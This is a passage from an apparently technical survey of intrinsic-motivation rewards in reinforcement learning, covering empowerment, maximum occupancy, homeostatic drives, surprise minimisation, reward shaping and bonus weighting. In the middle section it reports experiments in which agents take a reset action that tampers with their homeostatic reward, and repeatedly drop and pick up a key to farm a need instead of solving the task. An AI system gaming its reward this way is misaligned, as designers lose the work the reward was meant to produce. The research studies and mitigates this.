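One of his examples is an agent with a notebook. If it can make one of two marks at each step, n steps can produce 2ⁿ different pages, which is n bits of control. Walking on open floor gives only log₂(2n² + 2n + 1) bits. The notebook gives more control at horizons of seven steps or more, and at 20 steps it gives 20 bits, compared with 9.7 for walking. An agent that maximises potential empowerment only needs to keep the notebook within reach. An agent rewarded for the information its actual actions carry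 does best by filling the pages with random marks.

Continuous variables make the problem worse, because an agent can encode any amount of information in tiny differences. If an action with a standard deviation of 1 shifts a measurement whose noise has standard deviation σ, the channel carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits. That is 4.3 bits when σ is 0.05 and 6.6 bits when σ is 0.01. Without noise, the channel carries infinitely many bits even if the agent hardly moves.

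Ji and colleagues ran into this in practice. In the robot tests, they added noise to the classifier's input states so that a skill had to make a noticeable difference to earn any reward. They also restricted the form of the classifier. With a more flexible classifier, the four-legged robot's estimated empowerment went up, but the robot ended farther from the centre of the arena. In the ball test, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 with the restricted one. The researchers therefore judged success by distances and achievements as well as by the empowerment estimate.

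Belikov doubts that any change to the reward alone can prevent camping and suggests limiting the agent's energy. If actions use up energy and the agent has less control when its energy is low, it has to leave its toy to recharge. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) had already tested empowerment agents with limited energy, in a grid with four rooms and food in a corner of each. With a horizon of five steps, the agents preferred the middle of a room. The energy limit made them go to the food when their energy fell, but they only alternated between these two places for as long as the researchers watched.

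### When several agents seek control

Other agents could also dislodge an agent from its toy by disturbing its surroundings and competing for resources, but they can be toys themselves. Belikov describes two agents that exchange messages from a fixed alphabet. If one replies predictably, the other controls what it will hear next, and with 16 possible messages it has 4 bits of empowerment. Each agent can give the other this control, even if the messages have no meaning.

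*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics of empowerment to groups. Each agent treats its own actions as signal and everyone else's as noise. The algorithm adjusts the agents' hypothetical actions in turn until none could gain by changing its own, then uses the result to estimate each agent's empowerment. Each agent then takes the action that would most increase its own empowerment if the others did nothing.

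In the simplest experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn its own pendulum, and its empowerment measured only its influence over that pendulum's angle. A pendulum is easiest to steer when it balances upright. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to reach the upright position and hold the other down through the tendon. If the two had similar strength, both could end up upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. The strong agent was not rewarded for influencing the weak one, so holding it down was a side effect of controlling its own angle. This makes the case for emergence clearer here than in Crafter.

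The researchers then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment. The second agent now reached the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

They also studied a simulated flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn in the same direction as its neighbours. Under that rule alone, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and its members lose control over their headings. When each agent maximised its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. When 99 agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the 99 lined up with one another and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

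These patterns depend on what the agents observe. In a 2019 study, agents that kept open as many different future views as possible stayed together and flew in the same direction. Shah and colleagues contrast this with their own flock, which formed two opposing streams even though its reward also favours keeping options open.

### Rewarding varied paths

Empowerment rewards an agent for having options, even if it never uses them. The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, rewards an agent for using them. At each step the agent receives

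r = w_A · H(next action) + w_S · H(next state, given the action)

where w_A and w_S are weights. The first term is the entropy of the agent's own policy, so it is high when the agent chooses widely among its actions. The second is high when the environment responds unpredictably. The agent maximises the discounted sum over its whole future. In open space with nothing to fear, it does best to wander at random. Where some states are fatal, it has to plan, because a dead agent has only one action left and earns nothing ever after.

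With w_S = 0, this is the usual entropy bonus without the task reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot using a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus and the reward set to zero. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin. This suggests how an agent trained with an entropy bonus might behave once all its policies earn the same task return, if the bonus still applies.

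Maximum occupancy agents behave quite differently from agents that maximise empowerment. In the four rooms, they travelled through every room and went straight to food when their energy was low. When balancing a pole on a cart, where the pole could lean up to 36 degrees, they swung it from side to side, while agents that maximised empowerment or were rewarded for staying alive held it nearly upright. In a game of cat and mouse, a maximum occupancy mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to get at the food, and went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. Both directions kept the mouse alive, so they were nearly tied on survival reward, and only the entropy reward gave it a reason to vary its route.

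A positive w_S brings back the noisy-TV problem. When the researchers made movement in one room random, agents with a larger w_S spent more time there. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because they could not reliably get food in that room.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared the principle with empowerment and with active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent had to visit a source to find out whether it was full. An agent that ran out of energy died.

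The active inference agents had a setting that controlled how consistently they chose the best action. With the setting that brought their lifespan closest to that of the maximum occupancy agents, they made 3.8 trips between the two food sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agents. They also spent 41 per cent of their time on a food source, compared with 26 per cent. When set to choose the best action more consistently, the active inference agents lived much longer, for 4,883 steps on average, but almost never left one source, so they were safer than the maximum occupancy agents but varied their behaviour less.

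The empowerment agents also stayed near one source, but this is limited evidence about empowerment because their horizon was five steps and the other source was eight steps away. The other two kinds of agent took account of roughly the next 100 steps. The researchers did not try a ten-step horizon for empowerment, which would have required checking almost 10 million action sequences for each state instead of 3,125.

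The maximum occupancy agents' behaviour changed with their energy, although energy was not part of their reward. Above about 15 units out of a maximum of 30, they varied their actions widely and moved back and forth between the sources. Below that level, they varied their actions less and headed for food.

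## Satiable needs and the avoidance of surprise

The maximum occupancy agents went to food because a dead agent receives no reward. A designer can also reward an agent directly for meeting a need, so that the reward stops once the need is met.

### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state with variables such as glucose level and body temperature, each of which has a set point. D is the distance between the current state and the set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

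r = D_t − D_{t+1}

An agent therefore gets a positive reward from drinking water when it is thirsty, but a negative one when it has had enough, because more water takes it past its set point. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the same formula, multiplied by a constant, to artificial agents.

If the distance D goes from 10 to 6, back up to 8 and then down to 0, the rewards are 4, −2 and 8, which add up to 10. The intermediate distances cancel, so the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode is the starting distance minus the final one. Since D can't be negative, no policy can collect a total reward greater than the starting distance.

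Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over hills between two fixed points, where every climb cancels against a descent. An undiscounted agent could become dangerously thirsty, drink on the last step and earn as much as an agent that drank immediately. Discounting breaks this tie. If the agent ends at its set point, its return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The policy that earns the most reward then also minimizes the discounted sum of distances from the set point. With γ = 0.99, each step spent at a distance of 1 lowers the total reward by 0.01, before discounting. An agent at its set point does best to stay there, but the reward doesn't determine what else it does. If walking around a room leaves its internal variables unchanged, all routes through the room earn the same reward.

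An agent with no current need may still act if it predicts a future one. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, experimenters gave rats the same cue each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the ethanol, the rats' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with a homeostatic reward learned the same response, because warming up early prevented a larger deviation later.

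The theory also has to explain why animals find food rewarding before they have digested it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate the relief that food or water will bring. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs.

To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. If D is the squared deviation from the set point and each portion raises the internal variable by K, the agent overshoots by T/(2K). With T = 10 and K = 1, it stops five units past the set point. The constant also removes the cap on total reward, since the agent receives T every time it eats such food.

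### An action that resets the needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can remove its needs without doing anything to meet them. The experiments used two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns 1 point minus a deduction for the time taken.

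The agents also had three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need started at 0.5 in every episode and grew by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removed the need to grasp, and opening a door removed the need to open. D was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75. This was also the most homeostatic reward an agent could earn in an episode.

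Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step immediately gave the full reward of 0.75. This is a form of tampering, because the action changes only the internal state used to calculate the reward.

The agents trained for 2 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. They learned to solve DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 20 in each setting, with and without advantage normalization.

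| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | With reset action | Without reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 |

With normalization, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to all 20, but also giving the agents an action that reset those needs lowered it to 1.

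### Why the agents failed

The agents would have earned more reward by solving the task. Without solving it, an agent can earn at most 0.75 in an episode, however often it resets its needs. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps. An agent that resets its needs once and then follows this path collects 0.75 at the start and about 0.97 at the end, before discounting.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In the settings with a reset action, every layout had a solution worth at least 1.46 after discounting, but the trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7 on the same layouts. On a simplified grid, the best policy used the reset action once or twice and still reached the goal. Resetting added only 0.012 to its return when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew quickly.

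The agents didn't use the reset action compulsively either. They used it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew quickly, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their policies stayed close to uniform, with a median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, out of a maximum of 1.95. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door.

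Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the homeostatic reward was probably close to saturated from the start, so agents could learn little from it except when to press. A random agent would reset its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which should be enough to collect almost all of the homeostatic reward. The trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum. They reached the goal too rarely for its reward to have much influence. Of the 77 runs in which an agent reached the goal and later failed, only seven showed signs that the agent had partly learned the task before failing.

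The training objective also included an entropy bonus. Metoyer gave it the same weight in every run, so the collapse may depend on that weight.

Charging for the reset action restored the task. These are the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs and normalization:

| Price per reset | Successful runs out of 20 | Steps spent resetting | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
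| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the simplified grid, the best policy does not reset its needs when the penalty for doing so exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, it resets them once and walks to the goal, while most of the trained agents kept resetting them and failed. A penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the reward for success, but well above what resetting is worth to a perfect maximiser.

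### Farming a need

Even without the reset action, some agents farmed the need to grasp by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Picking it up only returned the reward they had lost while the need grew, so the cycle could not raise their total above the cap. Farming was a bad policy. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, the farming agents' other two needs rose almost to the maximum, so they earned between −1.54 and −1.27 in homeostatic reward per episode.

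With normalization, farming in DoorKey became more common as needs grew faster. None of 20 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, four did at 1/60, nine at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Without normalization, none farmed. Across three bonus sizes at a growth rate of 1/40, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with normalization and 0 of 60 without it. In a planned repeat with one bonus size, they farmed in 9 of 20 runs with normalization and 0 of 20 without it.

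Turning normalization off does not always prevent farming. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed reward for each event, with no cap, all 20 agents trained without normalization farmed it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. Agents with only the task reward also needed normalization to learn DoorKey at all. In KeyCorridor, agents with needs picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end, and every run solved the task.

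Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was a formula for the temptation to farm, based on the growth of needs, the discount factor and the weight of the homeostatic reward. It predicted that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 would leave at most two farmers out of ten, but seven agents farmed at either value. Another hypothesis was that agents farmed because they discovered farming before they found the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming to at most 4 of 20 runs, but ten agents farmed, compared with nine that started normally.

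Metoyer also expected most agents to go on tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and 12 of 20 to farm in KeyCorridor when needs grew by 1/20 per step, but neither happened. Knowing the reward formula was not enough to predict which habits the agents would learn. Agents did not learn faster when needs grew back than when needs stayed met. When exploring was the only need, agents solved DoorKey in at most 11 of 20 runs, compared with 17 for agents with an episodic novelty bonus. The needs seem to have helped mainly by rewarding useful steps such as picking up the key.

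### The dark-room problem

Keramati and Gutkin connect homeostasis to surprise. If the probability of finding an organism in a given internal state is proportional to e^(−D), then D equals the surprise of that state, −ln p, apart from a constant. An organism that stays near its set points therefore also avoids surprising states. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to perception and behaviour in general. It holds that organisms survive by keeping sensory surprise low.

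Critics object that an organism that minimizes surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a conversation in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what an organism's model of the world leads it to expect. A dark room will surprise an animal that expects light, food and company, but darkness is normal for animals that live in caves.

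Suppose an agent that minimizes surprise is in a dark room. Its model assigns a probability of 1/64 to darkness and divides the rest equally among eight outdoor scenes. Each hour in the room produces 6 bits of surprise, while an hour outdoors produces about 3. The agent should go out, even though the view outdoors varies and the view in the room never does. But if it updates its model from what it sees in the room, darkness soon becomes the least surprising view. The reply that such an agent would leave the room therefore works only if experience does not overwrite its original expectations.

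Chris Thornton, an information theorist, objects that this makes the principle too accommodating. In his example, four camera robots at a football match see a pink blob, and each minimises surprise under a different model. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob, and another does nothing. A third expects images with a checked texture, so it wanders off and finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees.

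Friston answers that evolution selects the models that produce the least surprise over time in a given environment. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that a dark room need not attract creatures like us, but doubts that the principle explains every important feature of how we came to be such creatures. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* also distinguishes explaining why an agent leaves a dark room from explaining why it explores.

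Built-in expectations can explain why animals leave the dark room, but an artificial agent may have none. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, point out that Friston's answer cannot be used when the reward includes no preferences. The dark room remains a problem for such an agent if it learns what to expect only from its own recent experience.

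### Staying calm in an unstable world

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents of this kind. Each agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen in the current episode, and its reward for a new state s is

r = log p(s)

The agent earns more reward in states that are more familiar under its model of what it has experienced so far. It has no fixed set point, so it can do well in a static world by standing still. Berseth and colleagues therefore tested it in unstable worlds, where conditions change whatever the agent does.

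In Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and an agent that doesn't clear rows soon faces an unfamiliar, crowded board. The surprise-minimising agents learned to play without losing, and did so as well as agents trained directly to avoid losing. In the shooting game Doom, they dodged fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. By contrast, agents with novelty bonuses created ever more varied patterns of blocks in Tetris, and a humanoid with the same kind of bonus jumped off the cliff.

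The researchers measured how much each kind of agent changed the entropy of the states it visited, compared with random play. In Tetris, minimising surprise lowered the entropy by 11.9, while seeking novelty raised it by only 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, minimising surprise lowered it by 2.9 and seeking novelty raised it by 17.2. The researchers therefore expected surprise minimisation to work badly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent acts.

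Minimising surprise can also require some exploration. In the game HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent until it finds a safe room. The doors change position each episode, so the search is surprising, but the safe room makes the rest of the episode more predictable. Agents rewarded only for low surprise did not explore enough to discover the room, but they learned to search for it when given an added count-based exploration bonus.

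In another experiment, researchers gave agents expectations like those in Friston's reply. A Tetris agent's probability model started with a picture of a desired board, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. Starting a humanoid's model with examples of walking helped it learn to walk. An initial model can thus specify a goal without a separate task reward.

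*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares the same reward in a stable and an unstable world. In a static maze, surprise-minimising agents stood still. On a grid with randomly moving butterflies, they caught the butterflies, which reduced the variety of what they saw. Agents rewarded for high surprise found the exit of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

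The researchers then let an algorithm choose at the start of each episode whether the agent should minimise or maximise surprise. It favoured the objective that moved entropy further from the level produced by random actions. These agents consistently solved the maze and learned to catch butterflies. On a small butterfly grid, however, both objectives changed entropy by about the same amount, so this measure barely distinguished them.

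Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a single reward instead:

U = information gain − λ · H(next state, given the rules)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty for randomness. Once the information gain has run out, only the penalty remains, and the agent avoids unpredictable events. Each press on the random screen with eight channels would incur a penalty of 3λ, while the unchanging room would incur none. In a fully learned maze without randomness, both terms are zero everywhere, so all policies tie again.

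### When the need comes back

How active an agent remains after meeting its needs depends on whether those needs would stay met if it did nothing. If they would, and nothing disturbs the agent, it has no reason to act. If a need grows back, the agent has to keep acting to meet it.

For example, suppose a need grows by 0.01 per step, D is the square of the need, and removing it carries a penalty of 0.01. With γ = 0.99, a perfect maximiser removes the need about every 25 steps. If the need grows four times as fast, the interval falls to about 10 steps. Between removals, the agent can do anything that still lets it remove the need on schedule. Metoyer's agents also used the reset action more often when needs grew faster, although their policies were far from optimal.

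An object that knocks a humanoid off balance makes its state less familiar, just as growing thirst moves an animal away from its set point. On the pedestal, the humanoid had to keep correcting its balance because the objects kept coming. In HauntedHouse, the agent could escape to a safe room that the enemies could not enter, and once inside it had little reason to do anything more. An unstable world may therefore keep a surprise-minimising agent active only until it finds a place where nothing disturbs it.

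## Keeping a bonus from displacing the task

A bonus that helps an agent find distant rewards can lower its score when rewards are easy to find. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) found that on Atari games needing little exploration, agents with a bonus could do worse than agents that took a random action now and then. Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without an RND bonus on 61 Atari games. The probability that the bonus improved the score was 0.49, so it made no difference overall, but it helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond.

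A small grid experiment reproduced the harm. An agent earned a point for each step it spent at a goal near the top, while red dots appeared at new random positions along a bottom corridor every episode. The dots stayed novel and were easier to reach than the goal, so agents with the bonus earned fewer points than agents without it.

Adjusting the bonus coefficient by hand is an unreliable remedy. Chen and colleagues tried several values in some games, and none helped consistently. In James Bond, a large bonus worked better than a small one, even though the game is considered easy to explore.

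### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Many added rewards change it. Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, cites an experiment in which a simulated bicycle received a reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

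The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this reward to every move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between a start and a doorway, and can leave through the doorway to earn 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight out is worth 0.99. A bonus of 0.1 for every move from the start to the doorway raises this to 1.09. But walking back and forth forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5, so the agent never leaves.

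If we replace that bonus with a potential of 0.1 at the doorway and 0 at the start and the exit, the agent earns 0.099 for moving to the doorway and loses 0.1 for moving back. The loss comes a step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.099 and the round trip earns nothing. Walking out earns 0.099 + 0.99 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.99, the same as without the bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

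γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has zero potential, potential-based shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, because the agent cannot change the potential of the state it starts from. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

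Potential-based shaping also preserves ties. If the agent can also reach the exit through a second doorway with a potential of 0, both routes are worth 0.99. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Shaping therefore acts like a change to the agent's initial estimates and adds no lasting incentive. It may still affect which doorway the agent uses, because an agent that learns to leave through the first has no reason to switch.

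### Taking the bonus back

Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form, because they depend on the agent's past as well as its current state. A count bonus rewards an agent for entering a new room and again for returning to one it has seldom visited, so the agent gains reward by making a round trip.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, correct this by paying the bonus as usual and deducting it at the end of the episode. The deduction grows with the delay to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 costs the agent 0.11 if the episode ends 10 steps later, and about 2,300 if it ends 1,000 steps later. Their more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), can make the deduction sooner. With a delay of D steps, the reward becomes

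F′_t = F_t − F_{t−D}/γᴰ

and the agent repays anything outstanding when the episode ends. The guarantee requires a bonus that doesn't depend on later actions, which excludes most forms of empowerment.

These corrections were tested in DoorKey with a count bonus that restarted each episode. With γ = 0.995 and a bonus coefficient of 0.025, an agent that waits gains more from the bonus than it loses to discounting on the first four visits to a square. Agents without a bonus never learned the task, while those with the plain bonus took 62 steps on average once trained. Five of the six corrected versions took between 36 and 51 steps, and the sixth never learned. The version with the shortest episodes failed completely at a coefficient of 0.02, so the ranking of the corrections is uncertain.

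These corrections are harder to make work in long episodes. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them in Montezuma's Revenge. When the whole bonus was subtracted at the end of the episode, agents never scored a point, because the final penalty became very large. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked best, but those agents still scored less than agents using uncorrected random network distillation (RND).

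They therefore proposed ADOPS, which estimates future points and future novelty separately. It lowers the bonus for an action that is worse for the task only if novelty would make that action look as good as the current policy. It raises the bonus for an action that is at least as good for the task if novelty would make that action look worse. A version that phased in these adjustments during training outscored plain RND, with 20 runs of each.

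In its ideal form, ADOPS gives all the best actions for the task the same total value, so the bonus does not break ties between them. The practical form never lowers the bonus for an action that is as good for the task as the current policy. If two routes tie, an agent therefore has a reason to switch to the more novel one but no reason to switch back. Novelty can still determine how the agent uses spare time, provided the agent loses no points by it.

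Another approach defines the potential over the agent's entire history. In Lidayan, Dennis and Russell's *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), for example, the potential can be the number of different states the agent has visited during training. They prove that a reward based on this kind of potential preserves the best policies at convergence if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Once the agent has visited every state, the potential is constant and each step adds the same small penalty whatever the agent does, so the bonus no longer rewards exploration and tied policies remain tied.

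### What the correction changes in MiniGrid

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined how bonuses change the behaviour of trained agents. They tested a count bonus, an entropy bonus and the ICM prediction-error bonus, each with and without GRM, and trained ten agents for each combination on five MiniGrid maps. The task reward was higher for faster solutions.

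The map closest to saturation was an empty room, where any path towards the far corner earned more than 0.9. Agents with a plain bonus covered more of the room than agents with no bonus, but mostly late in training, after they had learned to reach the goal well. Agents with GRM covered less of the room than agents with no bonus. This fits the theory, since GRM's correction removes the reward for extra wandering.

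Elsewhere, the effect of a bonus depended on the map. In the small DoorKey map, two of the ten agents without a bonus failed, while all ten with the count bonus succeeded. In a larger version, only agents with the count bonus learned the task. Four of ten learned it without GRM, and six of ten learned it with GRM. In FourRooms, where the start and goal move between episodes, all three plain bonuses lowered the average return. Agents with the entropy or ICM bonus spent too long searching inside rooms instead of moving on.

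The researchers also compared how often agents stood on each square with how often agents trained without a bonus did. On this measure, 0 means identical behaviour and 2 means no overlap. The first figure in each cell is for the plain bonus and the second is for the bonus with GRM:

| Bonus | Small DoorKey | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
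| Entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of agents without a bonus in only 5 of 12 cases. The largest improvement was in RedBlueDoors, where an agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Agents with the plain entropy bonus tended to ignore the blue door. Those with GRM learned to open both, though they moved erratically.

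A large difference isn't necessarily a fault, because the agents without a bonus hadn't learned the best policies either. In the empty room, they sometimes took a route with an extra turn. Agents with the entropy bonus and GRM followed the best route and still scored 0.78. The researchers did not report how much two sets of agents without a bonus would differ, so some of each figure may be ordinary variation between training runs. GRM's guarantee covers which policies are best, but not which one an agent reaches in limited training.

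### Letting task performance set the weight

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), adjusts the influence of the bonus during training. It trains a task policy to maximise the task reward alone, and a mixed policy to maximise

(1 + α)·r_task + r_int

where α is never negative. The algorithm estimates the task return J of both policies and updates α with a step size η:

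α ← α − η(J_mixed − J_task)

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus loses influence. The reverse happens if it earns more.

The two policies take turns collecting experience, and the algorithm uses each one's experience to update the other. It switches which policy collects when the objective stops improving. The task policy's update uses α·r_task + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the mixed policy's value function. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so what the mixed policy has learned can guide the task policy without changing which policies are best for the task.

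On the grid with the red dots, α fell for the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps as the task return grew. EIPO agents scored higher than agents with a plain bonus or no bonus. Across the Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on the task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for plain RND. The gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with the ICM bonus.

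EIPO compares the mixed policy with another policy that is still learning, so it can't distinguish the maximum score from a plateau. In the game Carnival, α fell near the end of training and the score jumped, which suggests that more exploration was still useful.

If both policies reach the maximum, α stops changing. The task policy's objective then scores all tied policies equally, but the mixed policy's objective still favors the one that offers the most novelty. The agent's use of spare time therefore depends on which of the two policies the designer runs.

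### Fading the bonus or separating the policies

A simpler remedy is to reduce β on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues found that this improved on a constant RND bonus overall, but the probability that EIPO beat it was 0.59. A fixed schedule can't respond to differences between games. During training, α rose in most games but fell in some, which suggests that the agent needed more exploration later on in those games.

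In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The early success may have come from the smaller bonus, since agents also learned faster when the researchers halved the starting coefficient in their own method.

A designer can also train one policy to explore and another to do the task, as in the earlier agent with 32 policies. Chen and colleagues tested a version with two policies that penalised the exploring policy for differing from the task policy. They compared the methods on the games where plain RND had beaten the task reward alone, using scores scaled by those of agents without a bonus:

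| Method | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant RND bonus | 385 | 86–757 |
| Fading bonus | 384 | 84–753 |
| Two policies with a penalty | 1.5 | 1.1–2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109–875 |

The intervals are too wide to distinguish the constant bonus, the fading bonus and EIPO. But the two-policy method lost almost all the benefit of exploration, probably because the exploring policy was penalized for moving away from a task policy that had found few rewards. The result doesn't show that separate policies fail without that penalty.

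The fading bonus kept its benefit in these games, unlike in the experiment by Forbes and colleagues. The schedules differed, and Chen and colleagues' version had a preset minimum, so some of the bonus may have remained throughout training.

If the task reward is saturated, setting β to zero or running a separate task policy removes the current reward for novelty, but behaviours that earn the full task reward remain tied. The agent may therefore keep behaviour it learned from the bonus. For example, if an agent has learned to inspect every room on its way to the exit, and the inspections don't lower its score, it gains no task reward by stopping.

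## Drives learned in training

A learned drive is a tendency left over from training that no current reward encourages. For example, an agent may keep inspecting rooms after its designers have switched off the novelty bonus. The designers chose that bonus, but training can also produce drives that nobody intended, because selecting for good performance also selects for any traits that tend to occur with it.

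### Searching for a good reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked what reward evolution would give an animal that has to learn. They separate an agent's fitness, which measures how well its whole life went, from the reward it learns from. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward, h is the history of an agent that learns from r throughout its life, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average over the environments the agent might face. Fitness serves as the task reward, and one of the candidates rewards the agent directly for fitness. The best candidate does at least as well as that one, and can do better because agents have limited lives and learn imperfectly.

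Singh and colleagues placed agents on a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. Closed boxes contained food, and an agent had to open one and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

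In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps, so every policy earned zero fitness for the first 10,000. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 at other times. Opening an empty box therefore gave 0.04 more reward than any other action. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they learned the way to the boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared.

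Agents with the best reward kept running between the boxes once there was food. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close. This took ten steps on average, longer than the average walk to the other box. Some candidate rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

The candidate drives could involve only hunger and the boxes, so a liking for opening boxes was one of the few drives the search could have found. The experiment shows why such a drive can be useful, but it is weak evidence about how often a wider search would produce one.

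### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying every candidate is impossible when the reward function is a large network. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used gradients instead. A network with weights η calculates an intrinsic reward, and a policy with weights θ trains on the weighted sum of that reward and the task reward. The algorithm then adjusts η to raise the expected task return J alone:

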